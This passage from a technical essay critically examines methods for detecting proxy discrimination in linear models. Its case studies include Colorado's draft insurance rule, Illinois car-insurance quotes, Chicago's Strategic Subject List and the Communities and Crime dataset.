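An exemption covers a justified variable whatever its weight in the model, and training can give that variable too much weight. Suppose that W = Z + U is a justified input and that the outcome equals W + Z. A regression that includes Z gives W a weight of 1. If the developer leaves Z out, the weight rises to 1.5 because W now also acts as a proxy for Z. The method of Yeom and colleagues cannot detect the increase, because the model's association with Z is 0.5 and its influence is 1 whether the model is W or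 1.5W.

Econometricians call this effect omitted-variable bias, which is the basis of a different test for proxies. An auditor fits a regression with and without the protected attribute and checks whether the suspected variable's coefficient changes. In the sickle-cell example, race adds no predictive information once the model includes the genetic result, so the coefficient should not change. The variable would therefore pass the test without an exemption.

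Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, link this test to draft insurance rules in Colorado and to a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of credit-based insurance scores. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would apply it to life insurers whose approval rates differ by race by five percentage points, or whose premiums differ by 5%. If the coefficient of any external variable, such as a credit score, differs between the two regressions, the insurer would have to treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem. Both regressions also include traditional factors, such as medical history and income, but the draft does not apply the test to their coefficients, so in effect it exempts the whole list.

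Taken literally, the Colorado rule would flag almost everything, because two fitted coefficients are rarely exactly equal. The rule is a draft from 2023, and the state had still not adopted testing standards when it reissued its guidance in June 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Huang and Hooker flag a variable only if the change in its coefficient is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original value. They tested this rule on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies across 923 zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver. The suspected variable was the area's average insurance losses, and the protected attribute was whether at least half the residents were non-white. With the usual formula, which treats the two regressions as independent, no change was significant. But both regressions use the same quotes, so their errors largely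 cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. With a correction for this, all 34 changes were significant, and 16 exceeded 10%.

The significance results need some caution. The paper's formula for the uncertainty of a single coefficient uses residuals, the gaps between actual and fitted prices, but its formula for the change uses the prices themselves. Using residuals in both would be consistent. Every company passed the significance test anyway, so the 10% cutoff decided which ones were flagged, and Huang and Hooker call that cutoff a researcher's judgment. An insurer would also very likely ask to exempt the variable they flagged, because it measures losses directly.

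The result also depends on what the auditor's regressions predict. The version that Tschantz describes retrains the model on real outcomes, while Huang and Hooker's version, like Colorado's, analyses the company's own prices or decisions. If the company's model is linear and the auditor has all its inputs, this second version can find nothing, because the inputs already reproduce the predictions exactly and adding the protected attribute doesn't change any coefficient. In the Illinois data the coefficients could change because the regressions left out much of what the insurers used to set prices.

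An auditor needs real outcomes and the training method to retrain the model, but can search for proxies with only the finished weights and the covariances. Both tests require data on the protected attribute. Colorado's draft would have insurers estimate race from names and locations, and Huang and Hooker warn that such estimates can bias the results.

Tschantz doubts that a change in coefficients reliably identifies a proxy when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are available and gives either one a weight of 1 when it is alone. Whichever input the auditor starts with will look like a proxy for the other, and the auditor can tell which one is the proxy only from knowledge of the subject. Lasso regression, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero, can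 give unstable results because either input may be dropped.

In the X₁ + X₂ example, the two tests give different results. If the real outcome is 2U, training gives both inputs a weight of 1. Adding Z to an ordinary regression leaves the coefficients undetermined, because X₁ − X₂ equals 2Z, so many sets of weights fit equally well. Ridge regression gives Z no weight and leaves the other two weights unchanged. It would therefore clear both inputs, while the proxy search flags both.

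## Tests on two policing datasets

Yeom and colleagues tested their search on two public datasets, one about people whom the Chicago police had scored for risk and one about crime in American communities. They expected weak proxies in the first, because the risk model's designer had said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination, and strong proxies in the second, because many of its variables correlate with race. The results matched both expectations, and each search took less than a second.

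### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the Strategic Subject List for the Chicago Police Department. It gave each person a score from 0 to 500 for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the page that accompanies the public data, the algorithm used eight inputs and left out race and sex:

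- age at the latest arrest
- number of times shot
- number of times the victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for narcotics
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- trend in recent criminal activity
- gang affiliation

Police used the scores to help choose people for home visits, which combined an offer of social services with a warning of harsher charges after any further arrest.

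The public file has 398,684 rows, one per person. Yeom and colleagues kept the people recorded as black or white whose data were complete, which left 290,085. They did not have the algorithm, so they fitted a linear regression to the published scores using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores, which they considered close enough for their purpose. But the other 20% could contain a proxy. If the real score is the regression's prediction plus a remainder, the remainder has an influence of 0.2, four times the paper's suggested threshold of about 0.05.

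Part of the remainder probably comes from information that the city did not release. Miles Wernick, who led the design, told South Side Weekly that the algorithm gave more weight to recent incidents and then adjusted each person's score for the scores of people arrested with them. The public file has neither the timing of the incidents nor the joint arrests. The adjustment could be a proxy for race if people tend to be arrested with others of their own race. It may not have affected these scores, though, because the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) indicates that Version 5, which produced them, no longer counted joint arrests.

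The table gives the results for race. The exact search looks for the component with the most influence, while the approximate search maximizes an overestimate of influence.

| Minimum association with race (ε) | Influence found by the exact search | Overestimate from the approximate search | True influence of the component it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8816 | 1.6933 | 0.8476 |
| 0.02 | 0.2263 | 0.6683 | 0.1874 |
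| 0.03 | 0.1090 | 0.3820 | 0.0987 |
| 0.04 | 0.0427 (stopped early) | 0.1432 | 0.0420 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 (stopped early) | 0.0270 | 0.0080 |
| 0.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0085 | 0.0027 |
| 0.07 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

With δ at 0.05, the model has a proxy at ε = 0.03, where one component has an influence of about 0.11. At ε = 0.05 it certainly has none, because even the overestimate of influence is only 0.027. At ε = 0.04 it is unclear whether the model has a proxy. The exact search stopped early at a component with an influence just below δ, and the overestimate is too high to rule out another component that reaches δ. Both 0.03 and 0.05 fit the paper's advice on thresholds, so two auditors could follow that advice and reach opposite conclusions.

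At ε = 0.05, the approximate search also did better than the exact one. A numerical problem stopped the exact search early, at a component about a fifth less influential than the one the approximate search found. Both components are far below the threshold, so the failure did no harm here.

The paper does not report the association between race and the stand-in's predictions as a whole, but the table implies that it is less than 0.01. If it were higher, the whole model would have met the constraints in the first row. The approximate search would then have returned the whole model, and the last column would contain a 1, because keeping every term in full gives the search's objective its highest possible value. (The search for negative correlations found no component with enough association.) A comparison of average predictions by race would therefore have shown little difference, yet the model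 has components with associations above 0.06, which is the kind of case the search is designed for.

The proxies for gender were somewhat weaker than those for race. The results may have been weak partly because the score mostly reflected age. In The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017), Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur fitted a linear regression to the scores and found that each decade of age lowered a score by about 40 points. Upturn, a research group that had followed the list for over a year, found that age explained roughly 89% of the variance. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% that Yeom and colleagues got from all eight inputs, since adding inputs to a regression never lowers the share it explains. The difference may come from the rows that Yeom and colleagues left out, or the effect of age may follow a curve that a linear model cannot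 fit.

Because influence is a share of total variance, a dominant input such as age makes every other input look minor. But the police were interested mainly in extreme scores. A deputy chief told South Side Weekly that the department had used the score, among other factors, to pick about 440 people for visits. That is roughly one in 900 of the people in the file, so an average over the whole file is a poor guide to who was picked.

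The test also doesn't cover how people got a score. According to the inspector general, an arrest within the previous four years was enough to get one. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of the city's black men aged 20 to 29 had a score. If police arrest one group far more often, that group can receive most of the attention even when the scores have no association with race.

### The exemption for gang membership

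Gang membership was more strongly associated with both race and gender than any other input. Yeom and colleagues tried exempting it because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violent crime. Every nonexempt component then had an association with race below 0.033, about half the previous maximum. They took this as a sign that much of the model's proxy use came from the gang variable.

With both thresholds at 0.05, there was no proxy to exempt. The exemption can change the result only at lower values of ε. At ε = 0.03, a nonexempt proxy might remain, because some components could still have an association that high and the paper does not report their influence.

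Asher and Arthur had already found that gang affiliation, which the file recorded for 16.3% of people, had "barely any impact" on the score. Wernick dropped it from the next version, along with narcotics arrests. Yeom and colleagues cite the article for the designer's claim about avoiding discrimination but don't mention this finding. The finding agrees with their table, in which the components most associated with race have almost no influence. But it also weakens the case for an exemption, since a developer who can drop a variable with little effect on the score hardly needs permission to keep it.

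The gang records were also unreliable. Officers filled in a Gang Arrest Card when they arrested someone they believed was associated with a gang, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Recent Developments on Chicago Police Department's Use of Gang Data* (2023). The cards covered 134,242 people, 95% of them black or Latino, according to the office's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021). The department had no procedure for telling people they were on file, hearing appeals or regularly removing outdated entries. The youngest person on file was nine, according to WTTW News' *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database* (2023).

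Police confirmed to Chicago magazine that the algorithm used the gang database, although the list marked only 64,947 people as gang members. Gang membership may well have the direct causal link to shootings that the paper looks for in an exempt variable. An officer's belief that someone is a member has that link only as far as the belief is accurate, and if officers suspect black people more readily, the record partly measures race.

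The Chicago Police Department ended the whole program behind the list on November 1, 2019. In January 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable. The department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, when it switched to a successor model, and both models counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. One district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates. The department's gang records remained after the program ended, and in September 2023 a police oversight commission voted unanimously to scrap the planned replacement database, WTTW News reported.

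Most of this came out after 2018, so Yeom and colleagues could not have considered it. But it shows that a user who knows only a column's name can easily exempt the wrong thing.

### Communities and Crime

The second dataset covers 1,994 communities and combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), its compilers chose 122 candidate inputs with any plausible connection to crime, and included many so that researchers could test methods for selecting and weighting them.

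Yeom and colleagues removed the inputs that measure race directly and those with missing values, which left 90. They then trained a linear regression to predict each community's rate of violent crime per person, as a naive attempt at predictive policing might. The protected attribute Z was the percentage of residents who are black minus the percentage who are white. A town that is 70% black and 20% white has a Z of 50. (A town with no black or white residents has a Z of 0, as does one with equal numbers of each, so Z leaves out other racial differences.)

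The recorded crime rate has an association of 0.48 with Z, and the model's predictions have an association of 0.65. The model as a whole is therefore a proxy at any ε up to 0.65, which an auditor could establish without a search. With ε at 0.85, the search found a stronger proxy inside the model. This component uses 58 of the 90 inputs and has an influence of 0.34. No single input has an association with Z above 0.73.

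That increase is too large to be due to chance. With 1,994 communities, adding 89 irrelevant inputs to the best single input should raise the association from 0.73 to only about 0.74, even if the weights could take any value. The increase is the paper's best evidence for searching combinations of inputs as well as individual columns.

Another component has an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so its standard deviation is nearly four times that of the predictions. The rest of the model must cancel most of the component's variation, which requires a correlation of −0.96 or stronger between the two.

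Exempting one input makes little difference because the many inputs that overlap with it carry nearly the same information about race, so the search finds another proxy that is almost as strong. Yeom and colleagues add that a cursory look at the variables in these proxies suggested that they were not justifiable anyway. They don't name the variables, so readers can't judge this.

### Does the model amplify bias?

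Yeom and colleagues describe the rise from 0.48 to 0.65 as the model amplifying a bias in the data. But an ordinary, accurate regression could produce the same rise. Let Y be the recorded crime rate and Ŷ the prediction, and suppose that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with Z. Then Y and Ŷ have the same covariance with Z, and the two associations differ only because predictions vary less than outcomes:

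Asc(Ŷ, Z) / Asc(Y, Z) = Var(Y) / Var(Ŷ) = 1 / R²

Here R² is the share of the variance in crime rates that the model explains. If R² is 0.74, the association rises from 0.48 to 0.48/0.74, or about 0.65, which accounts for the whole increase. Crime rates vary a good deal in ways the inputs cannot predict. The predictions leave out this variation, so their association with race is stronger even if the average difference between communities stays the same.

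This relationship has been known in educational testing since Darlington published it in 1971 (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). Darlington was studying T. Anne Cleary's criterion, under which a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for some group. For a test that is unbiased by this criterion, the correlation between score and group equals the correlation between outcome and group divided by the correlation between score and outcome. Squaring this gives the formula above. A less accurate test can therefore be more strongly correlated with race and still count as unbiased.

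The paper does not report R², so the calculation cannot show what happened in this model. But the assumption about errors is plausible. In the training data, least-squares regression makes the errors uncorrelated with every input. A combination of those inputs has an association of at least 0.85 with Z, so the errors can be only weakly associated with Z.

Without that assumption, the two published associations imply that the model exaggerates the difference only if R² is above 0.74. If R² were 0.65, predicted crime would rise with Z about 6% less steeply than recorded crime does, so the model would understate the difference. If R² were 0.80, predicted crime would rise about 4% more steeply.

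*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) defines "amplification" more strictly. Under this definition, a model amplifies a disparity if its outputs differ between groups by more than the thing it is supposed to predict, such as actual rather than recorded reoffending. Yeom and Tschantz point out that this is often impossible to test because only the records are available. If police record a larger share of the crime in black communities, 0.48 already overstates the real association, and a model that reproduced the records perfectly would amplify the disparity in this sense.

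### Unstable weights

The influence of 14.5 should be treated more cautiously than the associations because it depends on weights that the data barely determine. Four pairs of inputs in the original data, including total population and urban population, have correlations above 0.99, according to *Asymptotic Expansion of Risk for a Regression Model with respect to α-Divergence* (2017). These inputs have no missing values and don't directly measure race, so they were presumably among the 90.

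When two inputs are nearly identical, training can move weight from one to the other with almost no effect on the predictions. The variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated, where r is the correlation between the two inputs. At r = 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large and the standard error about seven times as large.

Such shifts can greatly change a component's influence, as in the earlier example of 10X − 9X′. Yeom and colleagues report a single fit, but an auditor could check for this effect by drawing many random samples of the communities, refitting the model to each and repeating the search.

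The association of a fixed quantity is much steadier. By the usual large-sample formula, the margin of error for the figure of 0.65 is about 0.03. In the much larger Chicago dataset, the margin for an association of 0.04 is only about 0.0015. These margins do not account for searching through many components to find an extreme one.

### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper questioned the use of linear regression on data with largely categorical inputs. A linear model can handle a yes-or-no input such as gang membership, so this is not a problem for the search for proxies. The objection matters more for the Chicago stand-in model, where forcing straight-line effects on the inputs may partly explain why the model leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained.

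Another reviewer objected that the experiments could not validate the method because nobody knows which proxies the real models contain. The reviewer asked for a simulated regression with known proxies, to see how often the method found them and how often it raised false alarms. The two hypotheses were indeed weak tests. A model with 90 socioeconomic inputs was almost certain to contain strong proxies, and the designer's assurance about Chicago amounted to saying that the algorithm left out race, gender and geography, which doesn't keep proxies out.

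The reply evidently included experiments of this kind, because the reviewer raised the paper's score to 7 and asked the authors to publish them. The final paper has no simulation. It adds a discussion of false positives and false negatives, but this covers only errors made by the search, not those caused by limited data. In the Chicago model with ε at 0.02, for example, the approximate search gives a false positive if δ is between about 0.23 and 0.67. If δ is between 0.19 and 0.23, it returns a component that is not a proxy, even though the model contains one.

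The same reviewer asked whether auditors should try several values of ε. The Chicago table supports doing so, because it shows how quickly influence falls as the required association rises.
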